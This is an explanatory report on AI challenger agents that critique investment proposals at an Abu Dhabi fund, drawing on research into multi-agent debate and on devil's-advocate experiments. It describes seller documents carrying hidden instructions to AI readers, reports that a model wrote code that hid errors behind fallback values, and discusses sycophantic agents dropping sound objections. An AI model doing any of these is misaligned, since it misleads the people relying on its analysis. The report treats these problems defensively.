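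An analyst can also leave this path without noticing, by asking Copilot itself instead of the Catalyst agent. One of Microsoft's models then answers, and Copilot now offers models from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Microsoft's general announcements of those models don't establish that each one runs in Emirati data centres. Even if every document stays in Abu Dhabi, an agent's repeated web searches about one mid-sized German manufacturer could reveal to the search company that the fund is thinking of buying it.

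### Why a state fund wants its data kept in the country

Other people could profit from seeing a fund's deal documents. A seller who learned the fund's maximum price would ask for it, and a rival could bid slightly more. If the target is publicly listed, anyone who saw the proposal could trade on it. Private investors face these risks too, but a state fund's plans can also reveal what its government wants to own, such as ports, mines or chip factories. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Gulf governments increasingly require sensitive data to stay within their borders.

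Local courts and regulators can protect data more easily when it stays in the country, but some foreign governments may still be able to obtain it. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities with a valid legal order require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. That can include data in a Microsoft data centre in Dubai. For an Emirati fund, it therefore matters which company controls the data as well as where it is stored.

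In its marketing, G42 makes two similar but distinct promises. It promises that Catalyst's processing happens inside the UAE, and that InceptionClaw's data remain within UAE *jurisdiction* under a set of controls called Greenshield, as Middle East AI News' *Inception launches sovereign AI super assistant for enterprise* reported. At launch, G42 (2026) described Greenshield as a way for a country to keep legal authority over its data "regardless of where infrastructure is located", so a system could meet the jurisdiction promise while running on computers in another country. A fund that cares about both promises should get both in its contract.

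### On its own premises, in a sovereign cloud or in a public cloud

Inception42 offers Catalyst in three settings and says data stay in the UAE in all of them. The settings differ in who controls the computers and which models the agent can use.

| Where Catalyst runs | Who runs the computers | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's own premises | The fund | Documents can stay in the building | Cost, and probably a weaker model |
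| Sovereign cloud | A local company such as Core42 | Local control with large-scale computing | The fund has to trust the local company |
| Public cloud | A global company such as Microsoft | Quick to start, little to maintain | A foreign company controls the machines |

Running the system on its own premises gives a fund the most protection, and IHC chose this for the second version of Aiden Insight. Inception evidently expects senior leaders to want this, because its partnership with McKinsey also promises on-premises products. But the fund then has to buy and maintain expensive chips. It may also have to settle for a weaker model, since OpenAI generally sells its best models only as an online service. If the fund keeps Catalyst in its own building but uses a model on Compass, the passages from step 3 still leave the building. Copilot is a cloud service too, so a fund that wanted complete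 isolation would have to give up the main benefit of the July arrangement.

Abu Dhabi's government has chosen a sovereign cloud as a compromise for its own systems. Core42's version runs on Microsoft's Azure with added controls, according to the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi, so the technology is largely the same as in the public cloud and the main difference is who controls access. That is probably enough for most Abu Dhabi institutions. An investment fund has a further concern because Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls Core42's parent company, has also chaired IHC, another large investor. If the fund and IHC wanted the same company, a business under the sheikh's control would be storing the fund's bid. There is no sign that Core42 has misused a client's data, but the fund would still want technical barriers, such as encryption keys that only it holds, in addition to a promise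 not to misuse its data.

The public cloud is the easiest way to try a challenger agent, and a fund could reasonably use it to test one on old deals whose details are no longer secret. It is less suitable for live deals, because the fund would save some effort but put its most sensitive documents on machines that a foreign company controls.

A sovereign cloud seems the most likely choice for an Abu Dhabi fund, given what the emirate's government already uses, but this is a guess. No known outside audit covers where Catalyst, Compass and Copilot process data when they work together. A fund could check much of this fairly cheaply by running a made-up proposal through the system while its security staff record every outside address to which the software sends data.

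## How an agent builds the case against a deal

Nobody has disclosed how the Abu Dhabi fund's system finds its objections. Al Bayan reported that Sanchez told the Sharjah panel that people should be able to review an AI system's decisions and trace the reasons for them. That is the closest thing to a design principle, but it could apply to almost any design. Researchers have published several systems that argue about investments, often with the agents' instructions and test results. The steps below draw on that work, and the fund's system may skip some of them or do them differently.

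The published systems mostly pick listed shares or screen startups. Those decisions, like the timing of trades, are easier to test than a decision to buy a whole company.

### Splitting the proposal into claims

Suppose a deal team wants to pay $500 million for a company that earns $50 million a year. The price is 10 times earnings, a ratio investors call the multiple. The team expects earnings to grow 12% a year and plans to sell after five years, again at 10 times earnings. The company has no debt and will pay nothing to the fund before the sale. The fund's hurdle rate is 9%.

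The usual first step is to break the proposal for such a deal, which might run to a hundred pages, into claims small enough to check. An agent told only to criticise the whole proposal would probably write a fluent essay about whatever it came across first. "The company will keep growing strongly" is too vague to check, but an agent can test "earnings will grow 12% a year for five years" against the company's record. The agent also has to look for claims the proposal leaves out. When the team keeps the multiple at 10, it assumes that buyers will be as keen on this industry in five years as the fund is today, and it may never have written that down.

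In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), agents that choose shares must number their claims and list the evidence, assumptions, level of confidence and "falsifiers" for each one. Falsifiers are findings that would show the claim to be wrong. A challenger agent could fill in the same form for every claim the deal team makes. The falsifiers are probably the most valuable part because the agent can then search for them. One falsifier for the 12% growth forecast would be that the largest customer's contract ends in year two.

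Checking a proposal's claims one by one won't reveal what the team left out, such as a new competitor. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evaluates startups for venture capital investors. The system avoids this problem by starting with four broad questions about the company, its team, its product and its market. One agent breaks each of these into smaller questions that suit the industry. Another answers the smallest questions first, searching the web if necessary, and uses those answers to answer the broad ones. A challenger agent probably needs to check the proposal's claims and also work through its own questions.

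### Finding the claims that matter to the return

Most claims in a proposal have little effect on the return. In this simple deal, only the growth rate, the sale multiple and the sale date matter much.

If earnings grow 12% a year, they reach $50 million × 1.12⁵, or $88.1 million, in year five. At 10 times earnings, the company sells for $881 million. The yearly return is the rate that turns $500 million into $881 million over five years:

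(881 ÷ 500)^(1/5) − 1 = 12%

The return equals the growth rate because the fund buys and sells at the same multiple. For any other multiple, the formula is:

return = (1 + growth) × (sale multiple ÷ 10)^(1/5) − 1

With 6% growth, earnings reach only $66.9 million, the company sells for $669 million and the return is 6% a year. With 12% growth and a sale at 8 times earnings, the price is $705 million and the return is about 7.1%. If both growth and the sale multiple fall short, the fund gets $535 million and earns about 1.4%. An agent can work out a grid of such cases in a moment.

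| Yearly growth in earnings | Sale at 8 times | Sale at 9 times | Sale at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| 9% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 12% | 7.1% | 9.7% | 12.0% |
| 14% | 9.0% | 11.6% | 14.0% |

The agent can also work backwards from the hurdle rate. To earn 9% a year, the fund has to sell for $500 million × 1.09⁵, or $769 million. With 12% growth, that requires a multiple of at least 8.7. At a multiple of 8, earnings would have to reach $96.2 million, which takes growth of about 14% a year. These break-even figures are often more useful to a committee than a pessimistic scenario, because the agent doesn't have to defend a forecast of its own. Committee members may find it plausible that the multiple could slip from 10 to 8.7 even if they don't believe growth will halve.

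The sale date is easy to overlook. If the fund receives the forecast $881 million two years late, its return falls to 8.4%, below the hurdle.

A real forecast also includes debt, taxes and payouts, usually in a spreadsheet with hundreds of linked cells. Language models can make mistakes in long calculations, so it is safer for the agent to use a calculator or run code. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), Zhao, Garber and colleagues at BlackRock gave their valuation agent a tool for computing returns and monitored whether the agent used it. But when Huang and colleagues used Claude to help program their system, they found that Claude often wrote code that hid errors or substituted a fallback value to avoid a crash. In a deal forecast, such code might replace a missing sales figure with last year's and produce a believable but wrong return. The fund can guard against this by having the agent reproduce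 the team's own 12% before it changes any assumption. If the agent can't, the fund needs to find out whether the agent or the team made a mistake.

### Searching for contrary evidence

The agent uses these calculations to decide where to search. It can look through the deal documents for past growth, customer contracts and the prices of similar companies, then turn to outside sources such as competitors' accounts, court records and the trade press. Searching for the falsifiers works better than a general search for "growth", which will mostly return reasons for optimism in documents that a seller prepared.

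Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist or the agent can't reach it. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) describes a system that searches commercial databases when official company registers have no data. The system explicitly reports any data it can't find, which makes the model less likely to invent it. Missing evidence can itself be an objection. If the seller has provided no customer contracts signed after 2024, for example, the agent should tell the committee.

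In the example, suppose the agent finds four recent sales of similar companies in appendix C of the proposal, at 7.5, 8, 8 and 10.5 times earnings. The main text mentions only the highest. Suppose it also finds that earnings grew 12% last year but only 7% a year in the three years before that. When the agent repeats its calculation, growth of 7% lowers the return to 7%, and a multiple of 8 lowers it to 7.1%, so either change alone would push the deal below the hurdle.

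### Ranking the objections and writing them up

A committee has time for only a few objections, so their order matters. Here the two objections imply almost the same loss, but the evidence on the multiple is stronger because it comes from the team's own appendix and concerns what buyers actually paid. Slow past growth may have a good explanation, such as a factory that opened last year. An agent could also multiply each loss by a probability, but for a one-off deal that probability would be largely guesswork, and a precise score might hide this.

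The instructions for debating agents in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) are a good basis for ranking objections to a deal, although they concern errors in a model's answers. They give priority to tests that would reverse the result, then to verifiable quotations and new points, and they penalize repetition. Applied to a deal, they would rank first any objection that can push the return below the hurdle rate.

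DIALECTIC ranks arguments by how convincing they are. A model scores each one on 14 criteria, including whether the premises are plausible and whether they support the conclusion. Another criterion is whether the argument makes its author seem credible to venture capital investors. Rewarding this in a challenger agent is questionable, because a confident tone can make a weak objection seem credible.

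Each objection also needs a source that a busy person can check. In the system by Huang and colleagues, software labels every figure in the agents' briefing, and the agents cite those labels. A fund could do the same with page and paragraph numbers. Ordinary software can then confirm that a quoted sentence appears on the cited page, but a person still has to judge whether the sentence supports the objection.

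From the example, an agent might write:

> The forecast return depends on selling at 10 times earnings, but three of the four comparable sales in appendix C were at 8 times or less. At 8 times, the return falls from 12% to 7.1%, below the 9% hurdle. To reach the hurdle at that price, earnings would have to grow about 14% a year instead of 12%. With 12% growth, the fund needs to sell at about 8.7 times or more. Evidence that buyers still pay at least 9 times for very similar companies would resolve this objection.

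The last sentence is for the deal team, which replies next. Suppose the team shows that the sale at 7.5 times earnings was a forced sale by a bankrupt owner. The other three sales average about 8.8 times, which gives a return of 9.3%. The agent should then withdraw its claim that the deal misses the hurdle and say that the deal barely clears it. It could also suggest making the deal conditional on a price of about $458 million, at which the fund would earn 9% even if it sold at 8 times earnings.

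Huang and colleagues made their agents answer criticism point by point. They also tested a separate checker that judges whether an agent's revised position responds to the criticism rationally or is sycophantic or stubborn. If the revision fails, the agent has to try again. A fund could use this checker on its challenger agent's response to the deal team, and show the committee the original objection, the reply and the revision side by side.

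### Teams of agents that argue about investments

One agent could do all of this, but most published systems divide the work among several. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential system modelled on a trading firm. Analyst agents write reports on a company's accounts, the news, social media and share prices. A bullish agent then argues for buying the shares, and a bearish agent argues against it. After a set number of rounds of debate, a facilitator agent chooses the winning side and passes the result to a trader agent. The agents communicate mostly through short structured reports because details get lost in long conversations.

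The test ran from January to March 2024. TradingAgents returned 26.6% on Apple shares, 24.4% on Google and 23.2% on Amazon, while holding the shares would have returned −5.2%, 7.8% and 17.1%. Returns this high look unlikely to last. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return above that of a safe investment relative to how much that excess return fluctuates, reached 8.2 for Apple, and the researchers regard anything above 3 as excellent. They attributed the high ratios to a period with few setbacks and said the cost of running the models had kept the test short. They compared the system with buying and holding and with simple trading rules, none of which uses a language model, so the comparison can't show whether the argument between bull and bear contributed to the returns.

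AlphaAgents uses three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that specialise in company accounts, news and share prices. When they disagree about a share, they take turns to speak, at least twice each, until they agree whether to recommend buying or selling. None of them is assigned to argue against buying. Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 15 technology shares over four months in 2024. When the agents were told to be neutral about risk, their portfolio beat an equal investment in all 15 shares. When they were told to avoid risk, it did worse, partly because technology shares were rising strongly and the agents had left many of them out.

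This result matters for a challenger agent, which is cautious by design. An agent that objects to risky investments will look wrong most of the time in a rising market and brilliant in a crash, so four months is too short to tell good judgment from a fixed attitude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a recent benchmarking study that found some financial AI research relied on short test periods in rising markets and on test data that had leaked into the models' training. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) adds that financial systems with several agents may owe their good results mostly to richer information or better risk management, and little to the exchange between agents.

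Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FinCom*, tested the exchange more directly. Their system imitates a small investment committee, with a supervisor and three specialists in research, quantitative analysis and risk. Under a rule called Disagree-or-Commit, each specialist must review the previous one's reasoning, then either identify an error or gap and correct it, or endorse the reasoning and add at least one new supporting fact.

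On 30 risk tasks written by the researchers, the committee scored 90.5% with the rule, which is a few lines of instructions, and 59.3% without it. A single model without tools or other agents scored 73.3%, so much of the gain only made up for what the committee format had lost. On 50 questions from an outside benchmark, the rule lowered the score from 66.0% to 58.7%, or about four questions. Another language model graded both tests. The rule seems worth copying for long risk analyses, but the evidence for it is still limited.

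DIALECTIC is the closest to a fund's work because it evaluates private companies. It writes five arguments for investing and five against. A critic agent criticizes each one, and the system scores and rewrites the arguments and keeps the best. It then adds up the scores of the arguments for investing, subtracts the total for those against, and adjusts the result for how cautious the investor wants to be.

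Bae and colleagues tested this on 259 startups that five venture capital funds had considered in 2021. They counted a startup as successful if it had raised a further large round of funding by September 2025, as about a quarter had. The funds had invested in only six of the 259, and two of those succeeded. The researchers concluded that DIALECTIC matched the precision of the human investors, but six is a very small sample. On the half of the data kept for the final test, the system's ranking scored 0.242 on a measure where a random order would score about 0.25. It did better on the half used to tune it. DIALECTIC can produce organised arguments on both sides of a deal, but in the final test the scores of those arguments barely distinguished successful startups from unsuccessful ones.

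Huang and colleagues reached a similar result with listed shares. They ran 210 simulations in market conditions from late 2021 to 2025, and a separate model graded the agents' reasoning for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and sound causal claims. Better instructions raised the average grade from 0.72 to 0.84, but the grades had almost no correlation with returns (0.03) or with the Sharpe ratio (0.07). Portfolios produced by debate beat an equal investment in every available share only 33% of the time.

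These two studies are the best reason to be careful with a challenger agent's output. A well-organised objection with evidence and clear reasoning can still be a poor guide to what will happen. However, quarterly share returns are extremely hard to predict, and some of a challenger agent's work is easier because it requires no prediction, such as finding a contradiction between page 12 and appendix C of a proposal.

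### Does debate add anything to a vote?

Running several agents costs more than running one, and having them debate adds to the cost. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked whether the debate is worth the extra cost. They gave five copies of a model the same question and compared two procedures. In one, the copies answered separately and the most common answer won. In the other, they read each other's answers and revised their own for several rounds before the vote.

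Simple voting scored higher than debate on average across seven tests. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy scored 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and voting 76.9%. With another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Almost all of the gap between voting and debate with Qwen came from one arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. The two were about equal on the other six tests. With Llama, voting was ahead on most of the tests.

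The researchers also gave a mathematical explanation, in which each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen. If 60% of the balls in every urn start out in the correct colour, then on average 60% of the new balls will be correct too, so the expected share stays at 60%, although the actual share in a particular urn may drift up or down. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

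Voting does better because separate mistakes partly cancel out. If five agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a question with two answers, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. Debate can weaken this effect, since agents that have read each other's answers are more likely to make the same mistakes.

The urn model assumes that agents count answers without judging them. An agent that could recognise a good argument would give the correct answer extra weight, so its belief would drift towards the truth. Choi and colleagues showed how much this could help by having the system keep any correct answer once an agent had given it. Average scores for Qwen rose to between 82% and 84%. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answers in advance, but it shows that the agents need a way to check answers.

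Most of the replies try to supply that ingredient. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that debate helps if the agents start with more varied answers and express more confidence when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise what they read in a debate, so that their beliefs move towards the correct answer on average. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), one small model gained little from debate while a newer one improved with each round. The paper's explanation is that debate helps when a minority of agents has the right answer and the others can verify it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites another 2025 theory, by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a vote. The two theories make different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other.

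The measured gains are still small. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a system that combined debate with a weighted vote scored 54.0% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 52.5% for a simple vote. The percentages fit the common 198-question version of the test, on which the difference would be three questions.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), the largest of these experiments, is also the least favourable to debate. It covers 23 openly available models and more than 5,500 runs. Debate corrected an agent's wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and made a right one wrong in 4.0%, so it did some good. But voting did at least as well with the same computing budget, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process and suppliers charge for. Giving agents different personas lowered their accuracy. This is a reason not to spend much effort telling a challenger agent that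 it is a sceptical investor with thirty years' experience, although Choi and colleagues found that personas helped in debates on medical questions.

These experiments mostly used small models, far weaker than those a fund could buy in late 2026. Stronger models may be better at recognising a sound argument. Choi and colleagues got the same result with a somewhat larger model, but they tried it on only two tests.

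Voting also works better for a question with one right answer than for finding problems in a deal. If five agents read the proposal and only one notices the table in appendix C, a vote would discard the most important objection. It makes more sense to run several agents separately, pool their objections, remove the duplicates and check each one against the documents. This keeps the independence that makes voting work and adds the checking recommended in most of the replies. Debate is then most useful at the end, between the agent and the deal team, because the team knows things the agent doesn't.

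### Invented facts and misleading documents

A hallucinated fact is easiest to spot when its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't contain it. It is harder to spot an error when the agent has misread a real source. For example, Appendix C might give prices as multiples of revenue, and the agent might treat them as multiples of earnings. The objection would be wrong even though every number in it matched the page. Software can catch a false quotation, but catching a misreading like this usually takes a person who understands the table.

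A second agent may help catch factual errors. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites earlier research in which debate between models exposed errors that a single model would have let through. The second agent should have the source documents as well as the first agent's summary, because the summary alone only lets it check for internal consistency.

An agent can also reason correctly from a misleading document. The seller wants a high price and supplies much of what a fund reads about a target. Suppose that $10 million of the company's $50 million in earnings came from a one-off sale of land, and the seller left this out of its summary. The company's regular earnings are then $40 million, and the fund is paying 12.5 times earnings. If those earnings grow 12% a year and the fund sells at 10 times, it earns about 7.1% a year, the same as if it had sold at 8 times under the original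 forecast. An agent that accepts the $50 million figure will miss the overstated earnings even if it tests the growth rate and the multiple carefully.

If a seller's presentation gives a figure of $50 million, a consultant's market study and a newspaper article may repeat it. An agent that counts documents will then treat the figure as confirmed three times. To avoid this, the agent should record who first produced each figure, and give more weight to audited accounts, tax filings and bank records than to a sales presentation.

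A document can also contain instructions to AI software, such as a request to describe the company favourably, that a human reader might never notice. The fund can tell its agent to treat everything in the deal documents as evidence and never as instructions, but models don't always keep the two apart. If a serious objection disappears when the fund adds a document with no relevant new facts, that document may contain such an instruction. The fund can spot these changes more easily by running the agent once with the seller's documents and once without them.

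### Objections that fit any deal

An agent that finds no real flaw can resort to listing general risks, such as more competition, the loss of key managers or higher interest rates. These risks apply to nearly every company, so they can't help a committee choose between deals.

In a sample report published by Zhao and colleagues, two of the concerns about "Company Z" were less useful than the others. The agents wrote that its shares were volatile, "with the price equally likely to go down as well as up", and that fewer of its shares changed hands than in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The second point is true of any single company in the index. The report also included more useful points, such as an operating margin of −14.5% and recent share sales by directors.

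To detect generic objections, the fund can remove the company's name from an objection and ask whether it would fit the last five proposals equally well. It can also run the agent on several unrelated deals and look for repeated wording. Requiring every objection to include a figure, a source and a finding that would disprove it removes many of the empty ones. For example, evidence could disprove "a competitor's new plant will add 20% to the industry's capacity next year", but not "competition may increase".

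The agent must also be allowed to report that it found nothing serious. FinCom's rule permits this because an agent may endorse the preceding reasoning, while the bearish agent in TradingAgents has to argue against the shares every time. A challenger agent could combine the two approaches by always giving its best objection and then stating whether that objection would push the return below the hurdle rate. The fund can learn how often such warnings are right only by recording them and comparing them with results.

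### Giving way when the deal team pushes back

Language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Huang and colleagues identified it as a main cause of failure in their debates. Over successive rounds of criticism and revision, the agents abandoned their own positions and chose increasingly similar portfolios. Their reasoning was best in the first round and declined after that. When the researchers added a mechanism to preserve disagreement, the Sharpe ratio improved by 0.14.

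Those agents were giving way to other agents. A human deal team might sway an agent more, because the team has real expertise and a reason to persist, and because suppliers generally train their models to be helpful to users. A team that replies "we know this industry and 10 times is normal" has offered no evidence, but the agent may still apologise and withdraw its objection.

If an objection becomes weaker after a reply that contains no new facts, that is a sign the agent is giving in to pressure. A fund can test for this before it relies on the agent by answering a sound objection with a confident but empty reply. It should also try a reply that contains real evidence, since an agent that never changes its position is no better. During a live deal, the fund could give the objection and the reply to a fresh copy of the agent that took no part in the conversation and doesn't know which side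 wrote which. An even simpler protection is to save the first version of every objection, so the committee can see the agent's assessment from before the team replied.

### Errors that several agents share

Five agents that run on the same model may agree because they have the same gap in their knowledge, so their agreement can make them look more reliable than they are. The 68% in the earlier voting example holds only if the agents make mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that voting can systematically lock in a wrong answer when models' errors are highly correlated.

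In the $500 million deal, a model might have learned from articles written during a boom that companies in this industry sell for 10 times earnings. Every copy of the model would then accept the team's assumption, and none would check appendix C. This failure is the hardest to notice because the only visible sign is that the copies agree. Identical wording or sources in supposedly separate reports are a clue, but a better one is that new objections appear only when the fund switches to a model from another developer.

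Giving the agents different material helps somewhat. In AlphaAgents, each agent sees only the data for its own speciality, so they at least start from different facts even though they share a model. Using different models is probably more effective. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams brought a benefit, and a simple vote captured all of it.

If the deal team drafted the proposal with the same model that the challenger agent runs on, the challenger may accept the proposal's assumptions because it would have made the same ones. The fund can reduce this risk with little effort by asking the team which model it used and running the challenger on a different one.

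## What objections do to a committee's judgement

A committee can dismiss a sound objection, or turn down a good deal because it takes an unsound one seriously. Researchers have run experiments on human critics in groups for decades, and since 2024 a few teams have run similar experiments with language models. None of the experiments described here used a real investment committee. Most gave volunteers a set case to decide, so they are better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size at a fund.

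### Why a committee might need an assigned critic

After months of work on a deal, the deal team can be reluctant to give it up, and may try to negotiate around a serious problem instead. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied this tendency to persist with a losing course of action, or even put more into it, in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*.

Committee members rely on analyses and proposals from staff specialists, which management researchers call the expert approach. Even an honest proposal makes the case for one side, and members who have all read it start the meeting with the same facts.

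Discussion may not bring out facts that only one committee member knows. Suppose one member has heard that the target's largest customer is looking for another supplier, another knows that its finance director is about to leave, and a third remembers a rival fund dropping the company. Each fact seems minor, but together they might be reason enough to reject the deal. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem that a group can solve only by pooling facts its members hold separately. Groups tend to spend their time on what everyone already knows. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: members have too much information to keep track of, some stay quiet, and the group settles on a favourite too early.

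Members may also defer to senior colleagues. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) formed groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and gave the seniors and the junior reasons to prefer different options. The group's decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The seniors also outnumbered the junior, so this result doesn't show how much of the effect came from rank and how much from being in the majority.

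People often explain such failures as groupthink, in which a group's wish to agree overrides its judgement, but the evidence for the full theory is limited. According to the review *Alive and well after 25 years*, hundreds of publications had cited the theory but only tens had tested it, and most of the tests in an earlier survey supported it only in part. The deal team wants approval and the committee mostly sees the deal team's evidence, which is reason enough to have a critic even without groupthink.

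### Experiments with human critics

In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. For the $500 million deal in the earlier example, a devil's advocate would argue that buyers won't pay 10 times earnings in five years. Someone using dialectical inquiry might assume that they will pay only 8 times and recommend buying a different company. Researchers usually compare these methods with the expert approach or with consensus, in which members talk until they agree.

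*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* noted that early results conflicted. Later results mostly favoured adversarial methods. In a 1986 laboratory experiment, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their groups and accepted the decisions more readily. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers, and the two adversarial methods again did better. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy improved on the expert approach, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear.

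The comparison with the expert approach matters most to a fund because an investment committee roughly follows that approach. It also suggests that a challenger agent can be useful without proposing a different investment. The extra criticism takes time, however. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups working on a complex planning task. They found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, but that the groups needed longer to finish their plans.

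Assigned critics can help with hidden profiles too. Roberto (2012) described an experiment he ran with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon in which groups tried to solve a murder mystery. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently. These groups did much better than the others. The critic's job was mainly to ask questions, which would help if another member had the missing clue.

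Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, examined why the adversarial methods worked. Groups that used them produced significantly better recommendations than their average member, while consensus groups did not. The researchers concluded that structured conflict made better use of each member's abilities.

If part of the benefit of considering objections comes from people working out the counterarguments themselves, a committee that receives a finished list from an agent may lose that part. It still learns any facts its members had missed. A fund could try to get both benefits by asking each member to write down the best reason against the deal before seeing the agent's list.

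### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued for years that a critic assigned to disagree is a poor substitute for one who means it. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant believed she was in a group of four, but the researchers had written the other members' arguments in advance. She learned that two of the others favoured low compensation, as she did. In some sessions the fourth member, B, agreed. In others, B argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. B's arguments for high compensation were identical in both cases, so only the participant's belief about B's motive differed.

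When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original opinion. This could be worse than having no effect, because a committee might leave the meeting more confident in a deal after hearing the arguments against it.

A follow-up experiment tested whether this happened because participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Some participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some didn't know either way. Measured by the number and quality of solutions participants produced, the sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates, including the one who believed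 the argument. So a critic's sincerity isn't enough if everyone knows the role was assigned.

Working managers seem to react similarly. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups in which everyone favours the same option tend to look for information that supports it. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. Confidence explained an important part of the difference, presumably because people who feel sure see little reason to look for evidence against their choice.

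A dissenter may improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members began with different favourites did better, even when none of those favourites was the best candidate, because their disagreement gave them a reason to go through the evidence again.

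These experiments are consistent with the ones that favour devil's advocacy, because they compare it with sincere dissent rather than with no criticism. An assigned critic is usually better than none, and a sincere dissenter is usually better still. A fund can't order its members to disagree sincerely, but it can put people with different knowledge on the committee and ask each of them for a view before they hear each other's.

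A challenger agent is very different from a sincere dissenter, because everyone knows that the fund told it to object, and it has nothing to lose if the deal goes badly. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A committee may well decide that it can't really argue with a program either.

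An employee who attacks a senior colleague's deal may be passed over for promotion, while a critic assigned to attack it gains little by arguing hard. An extract in Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* argues that assigned critics often fail to challenge the consensus vigorously and that the exercise can become a formality. An AI agent has no career to protect, so it can argue as hard against the chief executive's favourite deal as against a junior analyst's, and it can do so for every proposal without getting tired or making enemies.

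This reply explains why an agent will keep producing objections, but not why members will listen. Members may discount a critic that opposes every deal, but the discount should be smaller for objections they can check. Participants in Nemeth's compensation case had to weigh an opinion, so the motives of the person offering it were relevant. A member who opens appendix C and sees three sales at 8 times earnings or less doesn't need to know whether the agent is sincere. An agent's objections are therefore probably more persuasive about contracts and accounts than about the quality of the managers or the future of an industry.

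### Experiments with AI critics

The first substantial experiment, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Its 350 participants, in 120 groups mostly of three, had to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw the prediction of a separate AI model and then discussed the case with the group.

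The researchers had trained that prediction model on biased data to make it do badly on some defendants. They compared groups that had no critic with groups that had one of four versions of it. The critic challenged either the model's recommendation or the group's majority opinion, and it either asked a few questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

Of the four critics, only the one that attacked the AI recommendation throughout the discussion raised accuracy significantly, and that result was close to the usual limit for statistical significance (p = 0.047). If none of the critics had an effect, the chance that at least one would pass that limit by luck is about 19%, treating the four tests as independent. None of the critics reliably stopped groups from following the prediction model when it was wrong, which is when the groups most needed help.

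Members of the most accurate groups also gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and to the usefulness of what their teammates told them. Chiang and colleagues suspected that constant argument had made the discussions uncomfortable. The consensus groups in the 1986 study had been more satisfied but made weaker decisions. A fund that judges its challenger agent by how much the committee likes it could therefore keep a less useful version.

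The critic that attacked the majority opinion had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that its arguments weren't persuasive enough, or that it threatened people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. If the second explanation is right, an agent at a fund should criticise the deal team's proposal and avoid addressing the members who support it, so that those members can drop the proposal without having lost an argument.

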